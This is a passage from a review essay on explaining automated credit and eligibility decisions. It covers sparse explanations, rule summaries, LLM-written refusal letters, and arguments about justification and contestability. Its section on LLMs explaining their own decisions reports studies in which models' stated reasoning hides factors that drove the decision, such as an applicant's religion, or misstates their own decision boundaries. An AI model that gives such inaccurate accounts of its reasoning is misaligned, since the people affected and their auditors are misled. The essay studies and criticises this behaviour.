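A model may use dozens of features even though only one or two settle a particular case. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure this with the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV. They compare the refused person with a reference, such as an average applicant whom the model would approve, and count features in two ways:

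- SEV− is the smallest number of the refused person's features that must take the reference's values to turn the refusal into an approval.
- SEV+ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must take the refused person's values to turn the approval into a refusal.

Suppose the reference applicant has debt payments at 25% of income and a 60-month history. For the refused applicant, SEV− is 2, because both problems must be fixed before the lender approves the loan. SEV+ is 1, because either problem alone would make the lender refuse the reference applicant. For a lender that refuses only people with both problems, SEV− would be 1 and SEV+ would be 2. The counts differ between the two lenders, whereas the Shapley values calculated earlier were 0.5 for each feature under both.

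On the German credit data, three models that used up to 20 features had average SEV− values of 1.6 to 1.7 and average SEV+ values of 1.0 to 1.1. On the FICO data, SEV− averaged about 4 for one complicated model. The paper also shows how to train models whose decisions have shorter explanations. On a census dataset, this training reduced the count to 1 for every explained case with almost no loss of accuracy.

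Neither measure gives a full guarantee. Having no credit history may be enough to get the reference applicant rejected but not someone with an exceptional income, whereas a sufficient reason would have to hold for that person too. SEV− is also a form of counterfactual explanation, but it moves features to typical values instead of the nearest values that change the decision. This can avoid tiny changes to many features, but the typical values may be far out of reach.

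An explanation that compares an applicant with a reference person may use values the applicant could not have, such as a 15-year credit history for a 21-year-old. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives this example. Its method uses several reference people and compares each applicant with a similar one. This can lengthen the explanation, because more features may have to change to alter the decision when the reference is closer.

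Leaving out features that people cannot change can also leave some predictions unexplained. When *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* excluded age and sex from explanations of a reoffending model, 34.4% of the high-risk predictions had no explanation left. Retraining the model cut this to 3.35%, but accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. The paper warns that such exclusions may hide a model's biases, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh raise the same objection to actionable explanations.

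### Patterns and similar cases

A lender can also explain a refusal by describing how its model treated other people. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, developed a method that searches for patterns that fit the applicant and have no exceptions, meaning that everyone in the data who fits the pattern received the same prediction. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes an example from the FICO data, in which all 594 people with an external risk score of 63 or less and an average account age of 48 months or less were predicted to default.

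The method works for any model, because it needs only the model's predictions. On the FICO data, the shortest patterns had 2.9 conditions on average. But even when the method chose the shortest pattern with the widest coverage, 4.7% of the patterns covered fewer than ten people. Allowing two more conditions reduced this to 0.2%.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* calls these patterns "summaries rather than explanations" because they don't describe the model's calculations. If every past applicant from a certain postcode with a short history was refused, that would be a valid pattern even if the model never used postcodes. A future applicant could also fit the pattern and be approved, which can't happen with a rule taken from the model itself.

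The same paper uses these patterns to find similar cases. Its system collects everyone who fits the applicant's pattern, counts how many features each person shares with the applicant, and shows the five closest matches. Values in the same range count as shared, so risk scores of 73 and 75 might match. The user can then judge whether the prediction looks reasonable.

For the refused applicant, the closest matches might be five people with debts of 43% to 48% and histories of 9 to 15 months, all refused. These matches show that the lender treated similar people alike, but they don't show whether it refuses anyone with high debt or a short history, or only people with both. To find out, the applicant would have to see how the lender treated someone with only one of these problems, and a selection of near-identical cases can leave that person out.

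Similar cases can show how a model reached its decision if the model used them to make it. The lending system described above predicts by adding up points and looks for matches afterwards. Other models predict directly from past cases, for instance by taking a vote among the nearest ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) adapts a large pretrained network to work this way. Across 55 datasets, its three versions averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy, against 83.1% for the original network and 83.3% for several copies combined. Users can see how much each past case counted. But the network compares cases using 512 numbers it computes for each one, so it may be hard to see why two cases count as similar.

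Customers also compare themselves with each other. Lee and colleagues point out that someone refused a loan for too many missed payments will not accept that reason if another customer who missed more got one. Hyundai Capital therefore imposes monotonicity constraints on its rules, so any rule that excludes one person also excludes anyone who is worse on every feature it mentions. The lender can then answer the complaint by showing the full rule, because the other customer must have been better on some feature in it.

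### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual, or "even if", explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give the example of a person who is refused a $70,000 loan and learns that the bank would have refused even $10,000. This suggests that the size of the loan was not the main obstacle.

The refused applicant could get two such explanations. The lender would have refused them even if they had no debts, because their credit history was short, and even if they had a ten-year history, because their debts were high. The applicant can then see that fixing only one problem will not be enough. Neither explanation would be true if the lender refused only people with both problems. However, each "even if" statement covers only one alternative, while a sufficient reason holds for every possible value of the other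 features.

Aryal and Keane's method looks for a large change to one feature that leaves the decision the same, then adds a second feature that helps explain why. For example, a successful applicant might learn that they could have borrowed $65,000 because their credit score is fair. To choose the second feature, the method moves from the person's actual case to the altered one in small steps and tracks each feature's SHAP value, excluding interactions with other features. It picks the feature whose contribution rises most as that of the changed feature falls. The person sees no scores, but the reason given depends on feature attribution and shares some of its weaknesses. With a readable rule, the lender could find the reason without SHAP.

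In a user study, 15 people each read 32 loan scenarios and chose which of two explanations would be more useful to the customer. They preferred the version with the added reason in 69% of choices about approved loans and 80% of choices about refused ones. Another 15 people chose between plain "even if" statements that the method rated as good and ones it rated as bad. They preferred the good ones 69% of the time for approvals and 81% for refusals.

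The samples were small, and the participants were judging imaginary customers' loans. The preferred version contained everything in the plain one plus a reason, so the preference is not surprising. The study did not test whether people understood the decisions better, or whether they would have preferred a quoted rule, a counterfactual or a set of reason codes.

### Images, text and very large models

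Most of these methods need a table of meaningful features, because a person can assess a reason like "debt above 40%" but not one like "pixel 4,012 is darker than 0.3". Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels makes no sense as an explanation, and the two papers on SEV cover only tabular data. Aryal and Keane leave images and time series to future work.

Similar cases are more promising for images, and experimenters have compared them with attribution maps. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by matching parts of a photo to parts of training images. It might match the head and throat in a new photo to those of known clay-coloured sparrows, then add up the similarities to reach its answer. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. But a highlighted throat doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, shape or something else.

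Free text has no ready-made features, and a large language model has no short list of rules that a lender could quote. The lender could use the model to extract an applicant's income from a letter, then apply a readable rule to that figure. The rule would explain why an applicant with that income was refused, but not how the model arrived at the figure. If the model misread the letter, the lender could quote its rule correctly and still refuse the applicant by mistake.

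## Explanations written by language models

A lender can also use a large language model to write the refusal letter. The letter might put attribution scores into prose, explain a decision produced by fixed rules, or explain a decision the language model made itself. An auditor can check the first two kinds of letter against the scores or the rules, but can check the third only against how the model treats other applications.

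### Attribution scores in prose

Few applicants know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so researchers have used language models to turn such scores into short narratives. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether these narratives are faithful to the scores, and whether they are equally faithful for different social groups. They trained prediction models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and picked 100 people from each dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models wrote an explanation for each person, using prompts that contained the person's data, typical values among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

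To measure faithfulness, Van den Bulck and colleagues had a separate language model extract each narrative's claims about the features, without seeing the SHAP values. They then checked whether the claims gave the right value and direction of influence for each feature, and the right order of importance. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table shows the average accuracy across the four datasets.

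| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Most errors of direction (86%) presented a fact that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods", because they sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

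To find the cause of such differences, the researchers also removed or swapped characteristics in the prompt such as sex, race and age, which the prediction models had never used. When the prompt described young employees as older, GPT-4o mini's accuracy barely changed, so its errors came from their work histories, not their age. The two most faithful models showed no group differences in faithfulness.

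Even so, these two models wrote differently for different groups. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of law school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part. This was true, but it used up some of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4.1 used a less positive tone for boys than for girls, and when the prompt described girls as boys, the tone dropped to the same level.

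Neither model showed significant differences between groups when the prompt withheld these characteristics. The study may have missed smaller differences because it used one prompt template and 100 people per dataset. A lender using this approach would also have to send applicants' data to an outside company, and the small models it could run itself were the least faithful.

Even a perfectly faithful narrative has the limits of the scores it describes. In one narrative written for a loan applicant, the most influential factor was the loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The applicant might take 18 months as a target, but neither the score nor the average shows whether the model would have approved a shorter loan. In a sample dialogue from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a refused applicant asks what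 would have happened with a higher income. The system answers that the SHAP value for income would probably improve but that the outcome would still depend on other factors, so the applicant still doesn't know whether a higher income would have led to approval.

### Explaining the decision of a rule system

A language model that has the rules does not need attribution scores to explain a decision, but it can still leave out something the applicant needs to know. Arunkumar tested this with seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. Twenty language models received the rules, a request and the decision, and wrote 141,750 explanations in all. The default instruction was to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log.

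Arunkumar's main measure is "recourse validity", which asks whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision:

RV(e) = 1 if and only if D(y) = ALLOW for some y that matches x outside Δ

Here e is the explanation, x is the original request and D is the rule system. Δ contains the facts that e cites as reasons, except those that define what the person is asking for. For example, advice to apply for a different kind of aid does not help a student who wants a particular grant.

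The family described at the start, which had too much money and a suitable home of its own, comes from this test. The model Gemma-4-12B wrote in its explanation that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and it cited the correct regulation. But if the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, its application would fail again because of the home.

This failure is predictable from the rules alone, since a remedy has to address every sufficient reason. In six of the seven systems, for 95% to 100% of the refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason gave recourse. The exception was a set of access rules modelled on GitHub, where all the reasons involve the user's role, so changing the role resolves them all. Every possible combination of facts has equal weight in these percentages, so they don't measure how often real applicants face several reasons at once.

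The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed the test. The small open models have 8 to 21 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The four reasoning models are also open, and they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The five commercial models are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Reasoning models | Commercial models |
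|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The best commercial models passed in 99% of refusals with several reasons, so the problem is much smaller for a lender that uses one of them. Even these models still have difficulty with complicated refusals, where an applicant most needs a complete list of reasons.

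### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

A lender might try to catch bad letters by checking whether the reasons in them are true. This worked well on the small models' explanations of refusals with a single reason (AUC 0.93), but across all 20 models it was about the same as guessing for refusals with several reasons (AUC 0.49). Even among explanations that stated at least one sufficient reason in full, 37% would have left the person with another refusal.

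Arunkumar also asked three language models to judge the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.62. Asking instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named raised the AUC to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. A lender would therefore need to test the model it uses as a judge against the actual rules before relying on it.

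The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the pass rates of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. However, the small models' explanations became longer, and most of these models also cited more facts that had not affected the decision.

By contrast, asking three small models what the person should change hardly affected their pass rates. When Arunkumar applied their proposed changes exactly as written and reran the rules, the request succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases. In a separate test, 13 models, including two commercial ones, wrote explanations for the person who had made the request. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases. The recourse validity test is more lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it proposes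 a different change.

Language models read these explanations in place of people and chose which facts they would change after a refusal. When an explanation named one correct reason, their choices covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it named all the reasons, the figure ranged from 11% to 96%, depending on the model. People may behave differently.

The measurements also depend on a language model to identify which facts each explanation cited. However, in a sample of 200, its labels led to the same verdict as Arunkumar's own 95% of the time. The rules are simplified versions of the originals, and the food assistance rules cover only one-person households.

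### Language models explaining their own decisions

If a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no written rule to check its explanation against. Researchers therefore change the application, run the model again, and see whether it behaves as its explanation implies.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used this approach to look for facts that influenced a model's decisions but that it rarely gave as reasons. One test used 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In one example, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, describing it as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. Overall, the model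 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

The average effect is small, but a refused applicant who read the reasoning would have seen no sign of it. Arunkumar cites several earlier studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that written reasoning can leave out hints the model used.

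Short lists of reasons can have gaps too. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight models to match 100 synthetic clients with financial advisers and to name the three client features that had influenced each choice most. The result resembles a list of reason codes. They then gave each feature two scores:

- Necessity is how often the choice changed when they changed only that feature.
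- Sufficiency is how often the choice stayed the same when they hid all the client's other features.

In about 58% of responses, the model left out a feature that scored higher than one it named, whether the score measured necessity or sufficiency. More reasoning made these omissions less common for sufficiency. For GPT-5.4, they fell from 76% of responses without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

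However, necessity scores would be misleading for the refused applicant. If the model followed the lender's two rules, both problems would score 0, as they did for responsiveness.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small models predict loan defaults and found that the models' explanations often disagreed with SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports similar mismatches on financial data and suggests that the models rely on what a feature's name implies.

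A mismatch between a model's explanation and its SHAP values is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. AlMarri and colleagues asked a model which direction each feature pushed, but gave it only the feature's name and no application to assess. The answers therefore reflect the model's general beliefs about lending more than its account of one decision. SHAP values also depend on the comparison group, so a mismatch does not always mean that the model's explanation is wrong.

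### Counterfactuals about the model's own decisions

An applicant could also ask the language model what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three simple prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so they could run a model on every possible combination of feature values and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model to propose a change and checked the proposal in a new conversation.

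Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house's features so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Even when asked for the smallest change, the models found it in only 15% of cases across all tasks.

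Both kinds of error would matter to the refused applicant. A model's advice might be to clear all their debts and wait ten years, which would work but is far more than they need to do. Or it might be to reduce their debt payments to 43% of income, which would still be above the limit.

Random variation in a model's answers to the same question doesn't explain most of these failures, though *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness often ignore it. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of the proposals that had originally failed did so under every wording. The models they tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

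Larger models seem to do better at some tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But swapping "terrible" for "great" in a review is easier than finding a numerical threshold, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

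Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before making their edits. The edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators considered relevant. But they changed the classification less often, so a prompt can make an explanation look better while making it less faithful.

### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

These failures do not mean that models' explanations of themselves are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observers were five other language models, which made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

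(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Researchers can test a language model's explanations by measuring how much they help others predict its behaviour. Across 18 models, explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise accuracy from 70% to 79%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that an outsider lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also improved human participants' predictions.

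In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's decisions on average and still give an applicant the wrong threshold. It may be useful to an auditor who wants a rough idea of what the model responds to, but an applicant about to spend a year following its advice needs much stronger assurance that it is correct.

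### Whether fluent text can replace attribution or recourse

A language model can write a fluent letter even without the information the applicant needs. When Arunkumar had the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, explain refusals without seeing the rules, its pass rate on the recourse test fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing. In another test, three small models passed between 23% and 40% of cases by default. When they received a computed list of every sufficient reason, they passed 95% on average.

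A language model given the lender's two rules can state both limits in the letter, which then needs neither attribution scores nor a recourse algorithm. A model given only the refused applicant's two Shapley values could still write a convincing paragraph about both problems, and the applicant would have no way to notice that the limits were missing.

A lender that uses a language model to decide on applications could test the advice in a rejection letter before sending it. The lender would make the recommended changes to the application, run the model again several times, and keep only the advice that leads to approval. If none of it did, the lender would have to search for changes that do, which is algorithmic recourse. The language model would then only be putting the result into words.

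## Justifying a decision and giving grounds to contest it

A lender can accurately state its two limits in a letter without explaining why it is right to refuse someone whose debt payments take 45% of income. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this justification matters most to the person refused, and that no description of a model can provide it.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

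*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act by some standard. In the paper's example, John donates blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

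On their account, methods such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons but deliver rationalisations, because they fit a simpler model after the event. Nor do these methods supply normative reasons, since they don't track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand, provided that it is reliable and its use is justifiable. Explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for that:

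- It is not necessary, because doctors and patients trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works. They rely on clinical trials and on the institutions that oversee them.
- It is not sufficient, because a perfectly transparent algorithm for organ donation might weigh all the accepted factors properly but also lower the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding that algorithm would destroy trust in it.

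They also compare automated decisions with court judgments. A US appeals judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't try to discover what actually motivated the decision.

Babic and colleagues' main case is Tom, who is 57th of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the other 50, including Tom, are black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom could not learn from a score for each feature whether this ranking is acceptable, because that depends on considerations such as medical need, the chance of a successful transplant, expected years of life and equal treatment. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, but they leave open whether a justification should be based on the procedure, the outcomes or both.

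The sports car example also shows why explanation is useful, since people can object to the rule about cars only because they can see it. If the algorithm were a black box, a hospital could sincerely say that it ranks patients by medical need and be wrong. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding can give people grounds for distrust, and that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A justification therefore needs some check on what the system does. Attribution scores are one such check, but an auditor could also change the type of car in a patient's record and run the algorithm again.

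Babic and colleagues would not demand a justification for every automated decision. They think justifying individual trades in high-frequency finance makes little sense, but that people may have a right to a justification when an institution distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, much as they would for an appeal. Having to justify a decision exposes it to challenge, makes the institution stop and think, and shows respect to people who don't get what they need. A justification can also merely placate them, which Babic and colleagues consider a bad reason to offer one.

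### Justifications written for the people affected

Gillis and Simons argue in *Explanation < Justification* (2019) that "accountability requires justification and justification requires explanation", and that the form of each should determine the form of the others (quoted in Kolářová and Schmude, *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, 2026). In lending, this means asking first what the lender has to answer for, and then which facts it must disclose. To defend the refusal, the lender might show that people with debts above 40% of income default too often, and state that this applicant's figure was 45%. It would not have to calculate how much debt and credit history each contributed to the refusal.

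Kolářová and Schmude define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, and they give three arguments for providing them. First, people tend to treat an automated system as if it acted on somebody's intentions, so they want to know its purpose. Second, people who share the institution's aims may find an unfavourable decision easier to accept, while others will know what to object to. Third, having to state their aims makes developers and officials consider who is answerable for those aims.

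Kolářová and Schmude propose that a justification should be normative, present arguments from several points of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. Their two example sheets concern a system that Austria's public employment agency planned to use for rating jobseekers' employability. One gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles the institution said it had followed, and they suggest adding a further sheet on whether the system meets those principles.

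These sheets are illustrations, and the paper leaves their effects on people to future research. A jobseeker could read both sheets and still not know why their own rating was low. Kolářová and Schmude warn that a justification without factual backing can satisfy its readers even if the system discriminates, so they want institutions to provide descriptive explanations as well.

### Justifying a whole system

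Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, distinguishes five things that a government could justify when it uses an algorithm:

- why the decision was appropriate in one person's case
- why the decision rule is justified
- why the system aims at a particular target
- how, and how well, its developers trained it to meet that target
- how the system affects society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure concern the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the last three and publicly defend their choices, and calls the result a system-level justification.

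The argument is that a counterfactual helps a person reach a goal but gives the institution power over how that person lives. For example, a child protection system might tell parents to move home or stop drinking if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. Technical disclosure has a different drawback, because most people depend on experts to interpret it.

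Pamuk's clearest example is the algorithm the UK government used to predict A-level grades, which decide university places, after it cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling those students how to improve their predicted grades would have put the burden on the people the system had treated worst. They might have learned from a list of variables and weights that school size affected their grades, but not whether it was right to use it.

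The government's account of its aims was more useful because people could connect those aims to the pattern of lower grades. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Protests followed, and both the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk adds that the algorithm was legal, so the public was judging it by a political standard of fairness.

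Pamuk acknowledges that the algorithm did not use machine learning, which probably made it easier to trace the results to particular choices. Pamuk also discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine learning system that helps officials in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. In Pamuk's view, officials have not publicly defended the trade-offs they made. Even a good justification would achieve little without an engaged public and some way to sanction those responsible.

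To justify its system as a whole, the lender might report how many reliable borrowers the 24-month rule excludes and whether it excludes young people more often. But the lender could defend the system well and still have the wrong debt figure for the refused applicant.

### The case for explaining each decision

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people need explanations of individual decisions. Opponents hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation, because good outcomes come from accuracy. Buijsman replies, partly on procedural grounds, that people should have the means of self-advocacy that Vredenburgh describes, even if the outcomes would be the same without them. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but an acceptable system can still make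 mistakes in individual cases.

Buijsman adds that contesting decisions improves outcomes over time by correcting mistakes. If the data are wrong, a person only needs to see the data to contest the decision. If the data are right but the reasoning is faulty, they need an explanation, because they can't challenge reasoning they haven't seen.

Buijsman thinks current methods often fail to make opaque models understandable, so a strict requirement to explain models would keep opaque ones out of high-stakes decisions altogether. Buijsman applies the requirement to the final decision instead. At one health insurer, a model automatically approves claims with high scores, and employees assess the rest without AI advice, so someone can explain every rejection. In another case, a system suggests which tests a patient with possible sepsis should have, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results.

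A lender could do the same by letting a black box approve some applicants and having staff apply the two limits to everyone else. Staff could then explain a refusal without mentioning the black box. But applicants the black box did not approve would face a stricter check, and nobody could tell them why.

Buijsman, like Babic and colleagues, asks for reasons for the decision rather than a description of the model. They disagree over whether a person is owed the reasoning used in their own case or only a sound defence of the result. Neither position depends on attribution scores or on advice about what to change.

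### Wrong by the lender's own standards

To contest a decision, a person needs a standard by which it is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision maker's own standard, on the grounds that most disputes never reach a court and that a lender is more likely to give way on principles it already accepts. Let y be 1 for a person who would repay the loan and 0 for one who would not. They then define two kinds of correct decision:

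- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The lender grants the loan if the person would repay it, and refuses otherwise.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the person's true features, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ for the lender's threshold.

The actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses the model's estimate and the values on file, either of which may be wrong. It is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d* and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

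For example, a lender might require a 90% chance of repayment and refuse someone whose true chance is 85% but who would have repaid. The refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Since nobody can observe a future repayment, disputes usually have to be about the evidence.

"Normatively correct" here means correct relative to the lender's own aim, and leaves open whether that aim or the threshold is fair. Someone who thinks the 40% limit itself is unjust needs the kind of argument that Pamuk and Babic and colleagues have in mind.

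### Errors somewhere near the applicant

Explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions by revealing behaviour that conflicts with common sense. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, although asking for more money would normally make approval less likely.

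If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval at 1,382.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x and the threshold is 50%, so the lender should approve people above 0.5 and refuse those below. But the model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The table adapts their three examples. Anchors, the third method, looks for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases. Such a rule is much like a sufficient reason that holds only locally and with high probability.

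| Method | Person | Conflict with common sense | Why the decision is still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.2, refused | The model approves someone very similar, at 0.26 | The lender should refuse both, so the error is the approval at 0.26 |
| LIME | x = 0.6, approved | A higher x lowers the estimate | The trend is wrong, but everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 deserves the approval they get |
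| Anchors | x = 0.55, approved | The rule "approve from 0.25 to 0.75" includes people below 0.5 | The error affects those people, not the person at 0.55 |

They prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict does establish an error somewhere near the person. With counterfactuals and Anchors, the error is a wrong decision about some similar case, while with LIME it may be only an inaccurate probability. If the common-sense expectation is mistaken, the conflict does not establish an error. For instance, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is an adult.

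The theorems cover only these three methods, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to fall short too. They consider Shapley values even less suitable, because these scores depend heavily on cases far from the person's own.

A nearby error can still be a good reason to review the decision. A sensible loan officer, for example, would want to know why borrowing 38 more turns a refusal into an approval. But most models make errors somewhere, so the lender could admit the error and stand by its refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for evidence about the decision itself.

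### Equally good models that disagree

The models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate but can make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The model a lender ends up with depends partly on choices that its data don't determine, such as the random numbers used to start training.

Imagine 100 models from the same training process, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, if the applicant's data are accurate:

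P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it happened to pick, so it should tell applicants how many models give each decision. It should draw the models at random, regardless of the applicant's features, which would stop it from picking only models that agree with its decision.

Disagreement among models is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. The bound can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. With a split of 70 to 30, the lender could reasonably reply that most of the models support the refusal. Agreement is also weak evidence, because all the models may have learned the same error from the same data. A split is better grounds for having a person review the case than for reversing the decision automatically.

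### Wrong values on file

A person has a much stronger case if the decision was based on incorrect data. Suppose they can prove that their true features are x, not the x̃ that the lender used, and that the lender's model gives a different decision for x. The lender must then change its decision or question its own model.

The refused applicant earns $4,000 a month and, according to the lender's file, pays $1,800 a month towards debts. If $240 of that is for a loan the applicant has already repaid, the true figure is $1,560, or 39% of income. That is below the 40% limit, but the applicant still has a credit history of only 12 months, so correcting the error is not yet enough to overturn the refusal.

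Now suppose the lender also missed an account that the applicant opened 30 months ago. With debts at 39% and a 30-month history, the application meets both conditions, so the refusal was epistemically incorrect, provided the lender's rule is sound.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that to find such mistakes, people need to see the data the lender used and to have "what-if" access, which lets them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's output. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the applicant chooses the values.

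To spot a wrong value, people need to know which features are on file, but not how much each one contributed. The applicant can compare the $1,800 with their bank statements without a score for debt, and no score would show that the figure was wrong. They can then enter the corrected values to see whether the mistake mattered.

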